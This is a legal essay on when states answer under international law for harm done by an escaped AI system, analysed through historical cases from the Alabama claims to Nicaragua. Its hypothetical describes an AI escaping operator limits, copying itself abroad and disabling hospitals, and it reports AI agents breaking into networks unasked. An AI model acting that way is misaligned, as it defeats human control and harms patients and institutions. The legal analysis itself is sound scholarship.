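# When a state is responsible for harm caused by an escaped or autonomous AI system it hosted

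## How a state comes to answer for harm done by a private party

State responsibility is the branch of international law that determines when a country has broken an obligation to other countries and what it then owes them. In mid-2026 an AI agent belonging to the US company OpenAI hacked the Australian government's portal for health-spending statistics and accessed non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). Australia's deputy prime minister said that nobody had asked the agent to do it (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026), which leaves open whether the United States, as OpenAI's home country, bears any responsibility.

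When a private party causes harm, international lawyers ask whether its conduct counts as the state's own act and, if not, whether the state failed in a duty to prevent the harm. A state can be responsible on one ground but not the other, and each requires different evidence.

### One example with three countries

Suppose a private firm in State A trains an AI system and runs it on rented machines in a data centre in State B. The system bypasses the limits its operators set, escapes their control and disables the computers of several hospitals in State C. Neither government ordered or wanted this. The example leaves open how much officials in A and B knew beforehand and what they could have done, because the outcome often depends on those facts.

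An *escaped AI system* is one that acts outside its operators' limits and, at least temporarily, outside their control. State A, where the firm that built the system has its seat, is the *developer state*. State B, where the computers are, is the *server state*. A *host state* is any state on whose territory, or under whose jurisdiction, people develop or run the system, so either A or B can be one.

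The two hosts differ in what they can know and do. A's regulators could question the firm's engineers or demand tests before the system ran. B's officials may never have heard of the firm, but they can order the data centre to switch the machines off, which A's officials have no power to do abroad. If the firm uses servers at home, A and B are the same country and the distinction no longer applies.

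State C may pursue State A, State B or both. In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court for disputes between states, said that an injured state may pursue one wrongdoing state without pursuing the others. Each state still answers only for its own conduct, under its own obligations, so C might have a good claim against B and none against A.

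Some scholars doubt that the rules suit cases like this. In *State Responsibility in Crisis*, Allinson (2026) argues that they grew out of disputes in which one state injured another through a discrete act by identifiable people, and that private contractors, cyber operations and AI-supported systems rarely fit that pattern. In 2025 the ICJ treated the number of wrongdoers as less of a problem, and the hospital example is easier than climate change in that respect because it involves two possible wrongdoers rather than nearly two hundred. Allinson's concern about identifiable people is harder to dismiss when software that nobody was steering did the damage.

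### Attribution and breach

The rules for deciding whether A or B has done wrong come mostly from the *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), or ILC Articles, written by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. Under the ILC Articles, a state commits an *internationally wrongful act* when conduct attributable to it breaches an international obligation that binds the state at the time.

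*Attribution* is the legal step of treating what a person or body did as something the state did. A state can act only through people, so the law needs rules about which people act for it. Ministers, soldiers, judges and town councils act for the state because they are *state organs*, meaning they are part of the state under its own law.

Neither element is enough alone. If A's army had released the system against C's hospitals, the conduct would be A's, and C could easily name an obligation that A had broken. If A's health ministry ran the same system safely in its own clinics, the conduct would again be A's, but it would break no obligation. In the example itself, the hospitals are down, but nobody has yet identified an act by any state.

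The obligation has to come from outside the ILC Articles. Roberto Ago, the jurist who gave the Commission's project its structure, insisted on separating primary rules, which place duties on states, from secondary rules, which govern what follows when a state breaks one of those duties. The Articles consist only of secondary rules, so they include no duty to contain AI systems or to leave foreign hospitals alone. State C must find such a duty in a treaty or in customary law, and much of the argument over AI is about whether it can.

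C does not always have to show bad intent or harm. The Commission's position was that there is no general requirement of fault, and that whether fault is needed depends on the obligation. Genocide requires an intention to destroy a group, while other obligations can be breached whatever officials intended. The International Court of Justice said in 2025 that a state can be responsible whether or not its wrongful act caused harm, though harm and its cause matter a great deal once the injured state asks for compensation.

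A state also cannot use its own law as a defence. If A's statutes let the firm train whatever it liked, that may protect the firm in A's courts, but it gives A no defence against a claim by C.

### Private conduct, and the state's failure to prevent it

By default, international law does not attribute the conduct of private people and companies to a state. The International Law Commission noted that a state could, in theory, be made to answer for everything its nationals and registered companies do, but it gave two reasons for avoiding this: responsibility should attach to conduct that engages the state as an organisation, and people who act on their own account, without prompting from a public authority, are autonomous. So the firm's conduct is not attributable to State A just because the firm has its seat there, pays tax there and employs A's citizens. C would need something more, such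 as proof that A's officials instructed the firm or controlled what it did.

The Commission's commentary ties every act of a state to an action or omission "by a human being or group", and an escaped AI system is neither. Lawyers can instead try to attribute the behaviour of the engineers who trained it, the operators who lost control of it, and the officials who let them carry on. *Governing AI Agents Globally*, a Just Security essay from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, similarly concludes that the actions of AI agents are not directly attributable to a state.

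That does not settle whether State A is responsible, as a case from 1923 shows. Assassins on Greek territory killed the chairman and several members of an international commission that was marking out the border between Greece and Albania. The resulting dispute between Italy and Greece went to the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, which asked a panel of jurists when a state is responsible for such a crime. The jurists replied that a state is responsible only if it has neglected to take all reasonable measures to prevent the crime and to pursue, arrest and try the criminal. The killings were therefore not Greece's act merely because they happened in Greece, but Greece could be responsible for its own failure to take those measures.

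The Commission saw no difference in principle between an omission of this sort and an act, and it noted that states have brought claims over omissions at least as often as over acts. It gave the example of an embassy seized by private individuals. The country where the embassy is located is not responsible for the seizure itself, but it is responsible if it fails to take the necessary steps to protect the embassy or regain control of it.

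In the climate proceedings, the International Court of Justice said that when a state has a duty to regulate private actors with due diligence, the wrongful act is the state's own failure to regulate, so the private actors' conduct need not be attributed to it. The Court was responding to some governments' argument that they could not be responsible for greenhouse gases because private companies emit them. Due diligence is a standard of care based on the state's efforts, not on the result.

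On the same reasoning, State C can make two different claims about the hospitals. It can allege that A disabled them, in which case it must tie the firm's conduct to A's officials. Or it can allege that A failed to take the care it owed to C. The firm's independence is no defence to this second claim, which concerns what A's officials knew, what powers they had and what they did with them. The second claim looks far more promising for an accident at a private company, but the Court was applying duties it had already found in environmental law, and whether states owe each other a comparable duty over software is in dispute. Just Security says only that international law "arguably" imposes one, and adds that responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harm, while an AI agent's conduct may not be foreseeable.

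A third possibility requires no proof of a wrongful act. States can agree by treaty to pay for damage caused by a lawful activity, as a government pays when it takes private property for a public purpose. Under such a treaty, State C would only have to show that the damage fell within its terms. If A or B then refused to pay, that refusal would be the wrongful act. But C would first need to identify a treaty of this kind that the state it was claiming against had joined.

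### Attribution is not the same as tracing

Security specialists use the word "attribution" differently from lawyers, to mean finding out which machine, program or group of people was behind a computer attack. In the hospital case, C's investigators might trace the traffic to the data centre in B and recognise the program there as the one that the firm in A had built. Those findings alone would not establish that any state was responsible. The International Law Commission said explicitly that legal attribution does not rest on "the mere recognition of a link of factual causality". The ICJ had to clear up the same confusion in 2025, because climate scientists also use the word for estimating how much each of several causes contributed to an event.

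Attribution, which in this subject always means the legal step, still depends in practice on tracing. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal held in 1987 that a claimant must identify the actors, and their association with the state, with reasonable certainty. C must trace the harm to know whom to accuse and whose conduct to examine, and only then can the legal argument begin.

### What gives a legal statement its weight

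No world parliament passes international law, so the weight of a statement about the law depends on who makes it. The usual starting point is the list of sources in the Statute of the International Court of Justice, which sets out what the Court applies. Treaties and *customary international law* come first. Treaties bind the states that joined them, while customary law binds states because they follow a rule in practice and accept it as law. General principles of law come next, followed by judicial decisions and the writings of leading scholars, which serve as aids for working out what the rules are.

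An ICJ judgment binds only the states in that case, and only for that case, so a ruling against Albania or the United States places no direct obligation on State A. Judgments still have wider influence because the Court often cites its earlier ones. In 2025, it cited its decisions on pulp mills in Uruguay and the American embassy in Tehran to explain the standard for regulating private companies. The Court can also give advisory opinions, as it did on climate change, when a UN body asks it a legal question. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's briefing *Implications from the ICJ's Climate Opinion for Sovereigns and Businesses* describes that opinion as not legally binding but as having substantial persuasive authority.

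The legal status of the ILC Articles is harder to classify because they are not a treaty. The UN General Assembly took note of the International Law Commission's (2001) draft in December 2001, and governments have argued ever since about whether to turn it into a convention. The Assembly's Sixth Committee set up another working group on the question during its October and November 2025 meetings, according to the United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)* page for that session. The United States Mission to the United Nations' *Statement at the 80th General Assembly Sixth Committee* (2025) credits the Articles with two decades of "useful guidance", and the United Kingdom's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2025) counts them among the Commission's most important achievements.

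The United States is OpenAI's home state, so its choice of "guidance", a weaker word than "law", matters. But courts use the Articles constantly. The UN Secretary-General's *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts* (2025) compiles decisions by international courts, tribunals and other bodies in 41 pages, and the ICJ took a definition of attribution from the Commission's commentary that same year. Many of the Articles restate customary law and so bind every state. The ICJ has said this of the rule that a state answers for its organs. Others went beyond existing practice when the Commission wrote them, so a government that dislikes one of those can more easily argue that it never agreed to it.

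The ICJ can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, whether in a treaty, by a general declaration or for that one dispute. If State A has not accepted it in any of these ways, State C may have no court that can hear its claim, however strong the claim is.

### The firm's own liability

The firm's own liability is a separate question, governed by domestic law. Only states can be parties before the ICJ, and international law generally does not bind companies directly. Chatham House's *The ICJ's climate ruling* (2025) notes that even the climate opinion created no direct international obligations for businesses, but affirmed that states must regulate them. A hospital in State C might sue the firm for negligence, or C's prosecutors might charge it under a computer-crime statute. The Australian inquiry is to consider criminal charges against OpenAI. In August 2026, State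 attorneys general (2026) in the United States threatened the company with "decisive action" over a different incident, in which one of its experimental models broke into several computer networks.

Such cases can run alongside a claim between governments, and the result of one does not settle the other. A court in C could order the firm to pay for every ruined machine without finding State A at fault. It could also dismiss the hospital's suit because the firm had complied with every regulation, and A could still face a claim that those regulations were too weak.

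The two tracks do overlap in their evidence. Under the ILC Articles, a state's organs include those of its provinces and regions, so the acts of an American state's attorney general count internationally as conduct of the United States. If State A's officials had sent the firm a letter like the one of August 2026 before the hospitals went down, A could offer it as proof that it was taking care, but C could also use it to show that A knew about the danger.

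## The duty to stop harm leaving one's territory, 1872 to 1949

Britain lost an arbitration in 1872 largely because its government had received warnings and acted on them too late. Canada had to pay for damage from a smelter's fumes in 1938, and Albania had to pay for damage from a minefield in 1949. The claimant did not prove in any of the three disputes that the other government had itself done the damage. Lawyers still trace the duty to prevent cross-border harm to the smelter and minefield cases, including in *The Obligation Within the Obligation* (Okwori, 2026), an essay on cyber operations.

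### The Alabama Claims

Britain had declared itself neutral in the American Civil War, but a private yard in Liverpool built a ship for the Confederacy, the breakaway Southern states. The ship, at first known only as number 290, left port without its guns in July 1862. Two other vessels sent from Britain, the *Agrippina* and the *Bahama*, met it near Terceira in the Azores and equipped it, and it went to war as the cruiser *Alabama*. It reportedly captured and destroyed seventy American vessels.

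The United States demanded compensation after the war. Britain essentially ignored the demand for nearly two years, according to *Gone with the War?*, a history of the arbitration, and gave way after American politicians proposed neutrality laws that would have hurt British trade. In the Treaty of Washington of 1871, the two governments sent the claims to five arbitrators and wrote the rules for deciding them.

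The first rule required a neutral government to use "due diligence" to stop anyone in its jurisdiction from fitting out or arming a ship that it had "reasonable ground to believe" was meant for war against a friendly country, and to stop such a ship from leaving. The second barred it from letting either side use its ports as a naval base or to recruit and rearm. The third required it to use diligence in its ports, and over everyone in its jurisdiction, to prevent breaches of the other two.

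The treaty did not define due diligence. When the arbitrators asked for further argument on the term, Britain's lawyers replied in *Argument of Her Britannic Majesty's Counsel* (The London Gazette) that one must know the nature and extent of an obligation before asking whether a state has defaulted on it. The arbitrators held in *The Geneva Award in the "Alabama" Claims (1872)* that a neutral must exercise diligence "in exact proportion to the risks" that its failure would create for either side in the war. If the danger called for more than a government's usual routine, following that routine was therefore no defense.

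American diplomats had warned Britain about number 290 while it was under construction. Some of the papers about the ship went to Sir John Harding, a government law officer who had become insane without the Foreign Office knowing. On 26 July 1862 the Confederacy's agent, James Bulloch, heard privately that it was no longer safe to leave the ship in Liverpool, and it sailed three days later. British orders to detain it came too late to stop it.

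The arbitrators found that Britain had failed to take effective measures in time, despite the warnings, and that its pursuit of the *Alabama* after the escape was too feeble to release it from the responsibility it had already incurred. British colonies had then let the ship into their ports several times instead of seizing it. The arbitrators also rejected Britain's defence that its laws had not given officials enough power to act.

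The arbitrators unanimously cleared Britain of responsibility for five Confederate raiders, including the *Georgia* and the *Sumter*. The *Shenandoah* had left London as a merchant ship, the *Sea King*, and the arbitrators found no lack of care in letting it go. But it secretly took on more men at Melbourne, and by three votes to two the arbitrators held Britain responsible for what the ship did after leaving Melbourne on 18 February 1865.

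The tribunal awarded $15.5 million in gold, less than half of the $34.75 million the United States had originally claimed. It awarded nothing for the cost of chasing the raiders or for shipowners' expected earnings. Sir Alexander Cockburn, the British arbitrator, refused to sign the award, although he agreed, for his own reasons, that Britain had failed in its duty over the *Alabama* itself.

The award is limited as a precedent because the arbitrators applied rules on wartime neutrality that two governments had agreed between themselves. *Gone with the War?* points out that these rules clearly favoured the American case and were not yet part of general international law when Britain accepted them. State C therefore could not simply cite the treaty's three rules against State A.

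Their reasoning about time applies more easily to the hospital example. Suppose C's embassy tells A that the firm's system has been probing hospital networks, and A's regulator studies the letter for a month, then orders a shutdown an hour after the system has copied itself abroad. The order would do little for A's defence. The case of the *Shenandoah* is closer to the position of State B, the server state. B's officials have no reason to act against a program that looks like any other customer's. If they later learn what it is and let it keep renting machines, B could become responsible for the damage from that point on, but not for earlier damage.

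The comparison fails on intent. The first rule applied only to ships that someone intended to use in war, as the Confederacy did, but nobody intended the AI system to attack hospitals. To use the award, C would have to persuade a court to consider what the system was likely to do instead of what its owner intended, which the arbitrators never had to do.

### Trail Smelter

The Consolidated Mining and Smelting Company smelted zinc and lead at Trail in British Columbia, about seven miles from the American border. Sulphur dioxide from the plant drifted down the Columbia River valley and damaged farmland and timber in Washington State. Both governments knew about the damage by 1931, when a joint commission of the two countries reported on its investigation.

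In a 1935 convention, Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for all damage before 1932. A three-member tribunal would decide whether the Trail smelter had done any damage since then, what Canada owed for it, and how the plant should operate in future. The United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941) reprints the convention and the tribunal's two decisions.

In 1938 the tribunal awarded the United States $78,000 for damage between January 1932 and October 1937, including $16,000 for timberland and the rest for farmland and other land. The tribunal rejected claims for livestock and for property in the town of Northport because the United States had not proved them. It also refused to award compensation for the trade that local businesses lost when their customers became poorer, which it considered too indirect and uncertain.

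Lawyers remember the case for the tribunal's 1941 holding that no state may use its territory, or permit others to use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state. The rule applies only when the case is "of serious consequence" and "clear and convincing evidence" establishes the injury. The tribunal awarded no money in the 1941 decision because it found no further damage.

Both conditions came from the United States Supreme Court, which had decided several disputes between American states over sewage and smoke. The tribunal knew of no international decision on air pollution, and the convention had told it to apply American law as well as international law. The Supreme Court had reasoned that the power to order one state to change its conduct at another's request was extraordinary and should be used only when the wrong was serious and well proved. The tribunal thought the same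 reasoning applied between countries.

One of those American cases could count against State C. Missouri asked the Supreme Court to stop Illinois from polluting the Mississippi, and the Court refused after finding that towns all along the river, including Missouri's own, polluted it too. If C lets its own companies run similar AI systems with no better safeguards, A will bring that up.

If the hospitals had to turn patients away, C could easily show serious consequences. An hour without an online booking page might not be enough. C would also have to show clearly that this system, and not a criminal gang or a faulty software update, had disabled the computers, which would be harder. In the Columbia valley, by comparison, both governments had installed automatic sulphur dioxide recorders.

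The Trail Smelter case leaves uncertain how far a state must answer for a private company's conduct. The tribunal held Canada "responsible in international law for the conduct of the Trail Smelter", which could suggest that the company's conduct was attributed to Canada. But it also said Canada had a duty to ensure that the smelter's conduct conformed to Canada's international obligations, which fits a duty to prevent harm better. Canada had also consented beforehand. The 1938 decision recorded that Canada had "assumed" an international responsibility for the damage through the convention, and Canada had promised to carry out whatever the tribunal decided.

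The tribunal therefore never had to hold an unwilling government liable for a private firm. It did say that the general principle went back through international decisions to the *Alabama* case and earlier, and that Canada had not disputed it. C could rely on that part of the reasoning, but not on anything like the 1935 convention unless A had signed one.

The tribunal let the smelter keep operating. In 1938 it ordered a trial period in which the company had to hire a meteorologist and install weather stations and instruments at the stacks, so that it could adjust its operations to the wind. The tribunal expected a permanent scheme to prevent significant damage "without unreasonably restricting the output of the plant", and it imposed one in 1941. On that model, A could meet its duty by requiring monitoring and a reliable means of shutdown, while still allowing the firm to train AI systems.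 Courts and treaty-makers have since developed much more detailed standards of care for dangerous activities.

### Corfu Channel

On 22 October 1946 two British cruisers and two destroyers sailed north through the strait between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu, along a route the Royal Navy had already cleared of mines. The destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine in Albanian waters. The *Volage* struck another while towing it. By Britain's count, 44 people died and 42 were injured. Three weeks later British minesweepers found 22 moored mines in the same stretch of water.

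The United Kingdom and Albania agreed to ask the International Court of Justice whether Albania was responsible. *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949) sets out the court's reasoning in steps that a lawyer for State C could follow almost one by one.

The Court first had to decide whether the minefield had caused the explosions. Albania suggested that the ships had hit stray mines from the war, or that someone had laid the minefield after 22 October. But the ships were damaged where sweepers later found the mines, and the damage matched that type of mine. The Court thought any other explanation too improbable. C would similarly need to match the firm's system to whatever C's investigators recovered from the hospitals' computers.

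The Court did not determine who had laid the mines. Albania had no navy, and Britain hardly tried to prove that Albania had laid them itself. Britain argued instead that two Yugoslav warships had laid them with Albania's connivance. Its main witness, a former Yugoslav officer named Kovacic, said that he had seen crews loading mines onto the ships at Sibenik a few days earlier. The Court found this insufficient because such a grave charge required a degree of certainty that Britain had not reached. It also found that Albania's alliance with Yugoslavia did not prove a joint crime.

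Britain could still win by arguing that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever had laid them. That argument makes Corfu Channel especially important for an escaped AI system. C would have to prove that A knew, or perhaps should have known, that people were using A's territory in a way that endangered C. It would not have to prove why the system escaped, or that any person had released it.

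#### How the Court proved knowledge

The Court held that a state's control over its land and waters does not by itself show that the state knew, or ought to have known, about every unlawful act there, or shift the burden of proof onto the state. The firm's address in State A would therefore not prove what A's officials knew.

But control did affect how Britain could prove its case. A state with exclusive control of a place usually holds the evidence of what happened there, and the victim may be unable to get it. The International Court of Justice therefore allowed the victim "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", provided the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt. A state asked for an explanation also cannot just reply that it knows nothing. It may have to describe, up to a point, how it used the means it had to find out what happened.

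The Court drew its inference from two groups of facts, the first of which concerned Albania's behaviour. Albania had watched the channel closely since at least May 1946, when a shore battery fired at two British cruisers. Shortly before the explosions, its look-outs had orders to report every movement. When the British swept the channel in November, Albania protested angrily about the ships but not about the minefield, even though laying it without Albania's permission would have gravely violated its sovereignty. Albania also set up no inquiry into the explosions, although Greece did.

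The other group concerned what the look-outs could see and hear. The Court's experts estimated that the minelaying took two to two and a half hours, and the nearest mine lay 500 metres from the shore. On a moonless night in January 1949, the experts had a small, unlit motor vessel sail past one of the look-out posts. Observers heard its engine from 1,800 metres away and saw the vessel from 570 metres. The experts concluded that coastguards keeping a normal look-out must have noticed the minelaying. From all this the Court concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without the Albanian government's knowledge.

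State A's equivalent of a look-out post might be a government evaluator working inside the firm, or a rule requiring firms to report serious incidents to a regulator. If the firm reported on Monday that the system had twice tried to copy itself to outside machines, and the hospitals went down on Thursday, C would have strong evidence that A knew of the danger. A's behaviour afterwards would count too. If A complained loudly about C's investigators but never questioned the firm, its conduct would resemble Albania's in November 1946.

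Albania's look-outs belonged to its coastal defences, so the state knew what they saw. The firm's engineers are private employees, and A would not know about the escape merely because they did. C would need to prove that an official had received the information, or present facts showing that officials must have received it.

The Court's reason for relaxing the rules of proof also applies only partly to software. Albania controlled all the water where the mines were laid. A controls the firm's offices and, through its courts, probably the firm's internal records, while B controls the data centre and its network logs. Each state holds only some of the evidence and could truthfully say that it never saw the rest.

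#### The judgment and the sum

Once the International Court of Justice had found that Albania knew of the mines, it decided the legal question with little difficulty. Albania's lawyer had conceded that his country would be responsible if it had known of the mines in time to warn shipping. The Court based the duty on elementary considerations of humanity, on freedom of maritime communication, and on every state's obligation not to "allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights. Only the first and third grounds would be useful in the hospital case, which does not involve ships.

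The International Court of Justice voted eleven to five against Albania (official summary of *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)*, 1949). Albania stayed away from the later hearing on compensation, where Britain claimed £843,947: £700,087 for the *Saumarez*, £93,812 for the *Volage*, and £50,048 for the dead and injured (International Court of Justice, 1949). A minister confirmed in the British Parliament that the Court had awarded the full amount (Hansard, 1950). Albania thus owed the whole cost of the explosions, although Britain had proved only that Albania knew of the mines and kept silent.

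The Court also held that Britain violated Albanian sovereignty by sweeping for mines in Albanian waters in November against Albania's wishes. State C could likewise violate State B's sovereignty if its specialists broke into a data centre there to look for evidence.

### Actual and constructive knowledge

A state has *actual knowledge* of a danger when its officials know of it, and *constructive knowledge* when they do not know but ought to, because reasonable attention would have revealed it. The Court found from indirect evidence that Albania had actual knowledge. Lawyers have disagreed ever since about whether constructive knowledge would have been enough.

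The word "knowingly" is the obvious argument for requiring actual knowledge, and the conduct of the case also supports that reading. If it had been enough that Albania ought to have kept a better watch, there would have been little need to send experts to the Albanian coast and have a darkened boat sail past at night. The Soviet judge Krylov, one of the five dissenters, thought the majority had already gone too far. In *Dissenting Opinion by Judge Krylov*, he agreed that Britain had not proved connivance but objected to condemning a state on probabilities.

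Supporters of the wider view cite the Court's statement that control of territory does not by itself show that a state "knew, or ought to have known". They read this as saying that control alone proves neither kind of knowledge, and argue that the Court would hardly have mentioned the second kind if it could never matter. *Individual Opinion by Judge Alvarez* (1949) went further than the majority, arguing that sovereignty brings a duty to know about harmful acts wherever the state has authorities on the spot. An early comment in the American Journal of International Law, *Corfu Channel Case*, described Albania as negligent for failing to warn ships and for failing afterwards to look for the culprits, and a state can be negligent without actual knowledge.

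The Treaty of Washington also offers some support, since its first rule applied when a government had "reasonable ground to believe" that a ship was meant for war. That standard is close to constructive knowledge, but it comes from one treaty, and a different duty may require something else. *Due diligence as a secondary rule of general international law* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2021) notes that the ILC Articles contain no provision on due diligence, so C would have to argue from the duty it relied on.

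In Corfu Channel, the distinction between actual and constructive knowledge did not affect the result. Albania was keeping watch, and anyone keeping watch would have seen the minelayers, so the same facts showed both that it knew and that it ought to have known. The distinction matters when a government does not look. Suppose A has no evaluators in AI firms, does not require the firms to report escapes, and learns of the system from the news. If the law requires actual knowledge, A is not responsible for failing to act before then, and it can reduce its legal risk by asking its companies less. If constructive knowledge is enough, C can argue that a careful government would have asked.

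That incentive not to look is the best reason for accepting constructive knowledge, and the wider reading seems to fit the judgment slightly better. But it is not settled law, and C would be unwise to rely on it if it had any hope of proving actual knowledge. The wider reading also needs a limit, because a duty to know everything that happens in every private laboratory would bring back the presumption from territory that the Court rejected. One possible limit is what A's officials could have learned by using powers they already had. Whether they must also create new powers is more contentious. Okwori would extend the duty to monitoring computer networks, which some governments resist.

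### The duty to warn

Albania could have escaped responsibility if it had learned of the mines too late to act, so the International Court of Justice considered how much time Albania had. The Court assumed the timing most favourable to Albania, that the mines were laid the night before the explosions. A general warning to all shipping would then have been difficult, perhaps impossible. But a look-out reported the British squadron at about 1 p.m., and the *Saumarez* hit a mine just before 2.55 p.m. Albanian authorities had almost two hours, which was ample time to warn four ships in plain sight, but they did not try.

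Once it knew of the mines, Albania therefore owed a general notice to shipping, if time allowed, and an immediate warning to the ships it could see heading for them. In the AI case, the general notice would go to other governments and to the companies that maintain the vulnerable software. The immediate warning would be a direct call to C if A's officials knew that the system was inside the network of a hospital there. A could fairly say that no warning would have arrived in time if the system took ten minutes to get from the firm's machines to the wards, but not if it took three days.

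The Court did not make the duty depend on knowing who had laid the mines. By the same reasoning, A could not keep quiet until the firm's engineers had worked out why the system escaped. The firm's wish to protect its reputation or trade secrets would probably not excuse silence either while patients were in danger.

It is less clear how much a warning must contain. A captain warned of mines ahead can stop the ship, but a hospital cannot stop operating in the same way, and its staff could do very little if told only that an AI system was loose somewhere on the internet. For the warning to be useful, A would probably have to tell C what it knew about the system's methods, the accounts it had taken over and the addresses it was using, and update C as these changed. No court has yet required a state to provide this much information.

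State B would also owe a warning if its officials discovered the program first. They might know only that one customer's machines were attacking hospitals abroad, and not that the customer was an AI system or who had built it. They would still know enough to warn C, just as Albania could have warned the British ships without naming the minelayer.

If the firm's engineers discover the escape and tell nobody in government, A has no information to pass on. C would then have to argue that A should have required firms to report escapes. C could cite the instruments that the Trail Smelter tribunal ordered for the plant, but Corfu Channel would help it much less, because Albania's look-outs were already under orders to report.

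## When militants and armed groups act for a state: the cases of 1980 to 1999

Britain never proved that Albania took part in laying the mines in the Corfu Channel. In three later cases, the government had much closer ties to the people who did the harm. Iran's leaders praised the militants who had seized the American embassy in Tehran, the United States paid and armed rebels in Nicaragua, and Yugoslavia backed the Bosnian Serb army. Judges had to decide when such backing makes a group's conduct the state's own, and by 1999 two international courts disagreed.

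### Tehran Hostages

An armed group had already seized the American embassy once, on 14 February 1979, during the unrest of the revolution. An Iranian deputy prime minister arrived with Revolutionary Guards and returned it to the Americans. In October, as the deposed Shah prepared to enter the United States for medical treatment, Iran's foreign minister twice promised that Iran would keep protecting the embassy.

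On 4 November, during a demonstration of about 3,000 people, an armed group of several hundred overran the compound. The Iranian guards made no apparent effort to stop them. The attack lasted about three hours. American diplomats, including one who was at the Iranian foreign ministry, called repeatedly for help, but none came. The militants took the staff hostage, and the next day other militants seized the American consulates in Tabriz and Shiraz.

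The International Court of Justice's *United States Diplomatic and Consular Staff in Tehran* (1980) examined the attack on the US embassy separately from the long occupation that followed. Nobody had suggested that the militants were Iranian officials, so the attack could be Iran's act only if some organ of the Iranian state had assigned them that specific operation.

The best evidence for this was a message of 1 November in which Ayatollah Khomeini, the country's religious leader, urged students to expand their attacks on the United States and Israel. The Court thought the message too general to be an order to seize the embassy, and noted that the militants said the plan was their own. Khomeini reportedly telephoned his congratulations on the evening of the attack, but the Court held that praise after the event did not alter the attack's "initially independent and unofficial character".

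Iran was still responsible for failing to stop the attack. The Vienna conventions on diplomatic and consular relations required it to take appropriate steps to protect the embassy and consulates. The Court found that Iranian officials knew of this duty, knew from the calls for help that they had to act, had the means to do so, and did nothing. By contrast, the Court noted, police had protected the same embassy from a crowd of about 5,000 three days earlier, and the authorities quickly ended or prevented invasions of other countries' missions that winter. The Court concluded that the failure was due to more than negligence or a lack of means.

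#### How the occupation became Iran's own act

On 5 November the foreign minister said that the students' action had the government's "endorsement and support". Khomeini publicly praised it the same day and refused to tell the students to leave, although on 6 November he ordered a different group to leave the Iraqi consulate in Kermanshah. On 7 November he forbade officials to meet the American president's envoys.

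The International Court of Justice gave most weight to a decree of 17 November, in which Khomeini declared that the embassy and the hostages would stay as they were until the United States handed over the Shah for trial and returned his property. Other Iranian authorities followed and repeated this policy. The Court found that when Khomeini and other state organs approved the occupation and decided to continue it, the occupation became an act of Iran and the militants became its agents.

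Public approval alone was therefore not enough to make the occupation an act of the Iranian state. Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and also chose to prolong it to put pressure on the United States. The Court did not give an exact date for the change, but it later referred to the situation "created by the decree", which points to 17 November. It did not retroactively attribute the attack of 4 November to Iran. In Article 11 of the ILC Articles, the International Law Commission later included a rule on conduct that a state adopts as its own.

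The change also meant that Iran was breaking different obligations. It had previously failed to protect the embassy from others, but now its own agents were occupying a foreign mission and detaining diplomats, which the conventions forbid outright. The International Court of Justice considered these breaches even more serious than the original failure. According to its summary of the case, the Court held by twelve votes to three that Iran owed reparation, but set no amount because the breaches were continuing.

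Proof was unusually easy to find because Iran's leaders had publicly announced their approval, even though Iran took no part in the hearings and the United States relied heavily on press and broadcast reports. A government that supports a group secretly leaves much less evidence.

### Nicaragua v. United States

After President Anastasio Somoza of Nicaragua lost power in July 1979, opponents of the new Sandinista government took up arms. The two main groups were the FDN on the Honduran border and the ARDE on the Costa Rican border, and their fighters became known as the contras. Nicaragua sued the United States in April 1984. It accused the contras of torture, rape, kidnapping, and killing prisoners and civilians, and argued that these were acts of the United States because the contras were mercenaries with no real autonomy. The United States stopped taking part after the Court ruled that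 it could hear the case.

In *Military and Paramilitary Activities*, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organised the FDN, a contra group. The United States had also supplied intelligence on Sandinista troop movements, provided aircraft and helped to choose the group's leaders. American advisers had planned some operations, or at least worked closely with the contras who did. According to press reports that the Court cited, the contra force grew from 500 men in December 1981 to 12,000 in November 1983, after American money began to arrive. Congress allowed up to $24 million for the contras in the 1984 fiscal year.

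The Court considered whether the contras were so dependent on the United States, and so controlled by it, that the law should treat them as a US organ. The contras had depended on US aid in their first years, and the power to cut off that aid gave the United States potential control over them. But there was no clear evidence that the United States had used that power to control them in all fields. Nicaragua also undermined the claim of complete dependence by saying that the contras had kept fighting after US military aid ended in the autumn of 1984.

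#### The effective control test

The International Court of Justice held that the contras' alleged violations could still count as American acts if Nicaragua proved that the United States had "effective control of the military or paramilitary operations" in which they occurred. It was not enough for the United States to have financed, organised, trained, supplied and equipped the contras, selected their targets and planned the whole of their operation, even if its role was "preponderant or decisive".

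The Court reasoned that the contras could well have committed such acts without American control. An adviser could help pick a village as a target without telling anyone to shoot prisoners there. Since the Court did not attribute the contras' conduct to the United States, it did not have to decide whether they had committed the abuses.

The Court's wording leaves some doubt about how strict the test is. "Effective control" refers to control of the operation, so a state that ran a raid might be responsible for murders committed during it. But the Court also said that general control would not show that the United States had "directed or enforced" the unlawful acts themselves, which suggests that Nicaragua had to prove an order to commit them. A claimant will prefer the first reading, because governments rarely put an order to kill civilians in writing.

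#### What the United States did answer for

Nicaragua had more success with its claims about attacks that the contras had not carried out. The CIA also used its own paid operatives, whom it reportedly called "Unilaterally Controlled Latino Assets". The Court found that the American president had authorised a government agency to lay mines in Nicaraguan ports. People paid by that agency laid the mines in early 1984, on its instructions and under the supervision of American agents.

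The operatives also attacked ports, oil installations and a naval base. At Corinto in October 1983, they destroyed five storage tanks and millions of gallons of fuel. Nicaragua did not prove that any American soldier took a direct part, but the Court attributed the attacks to the United States because American agents had taken part in planning, directing, supporting and executing them. The Court did not attribute an air raid on Managua airport to the United States. The ARDE had reportedly bought the plane from the CIA, but nothing showed that the CIA had planned the raid.

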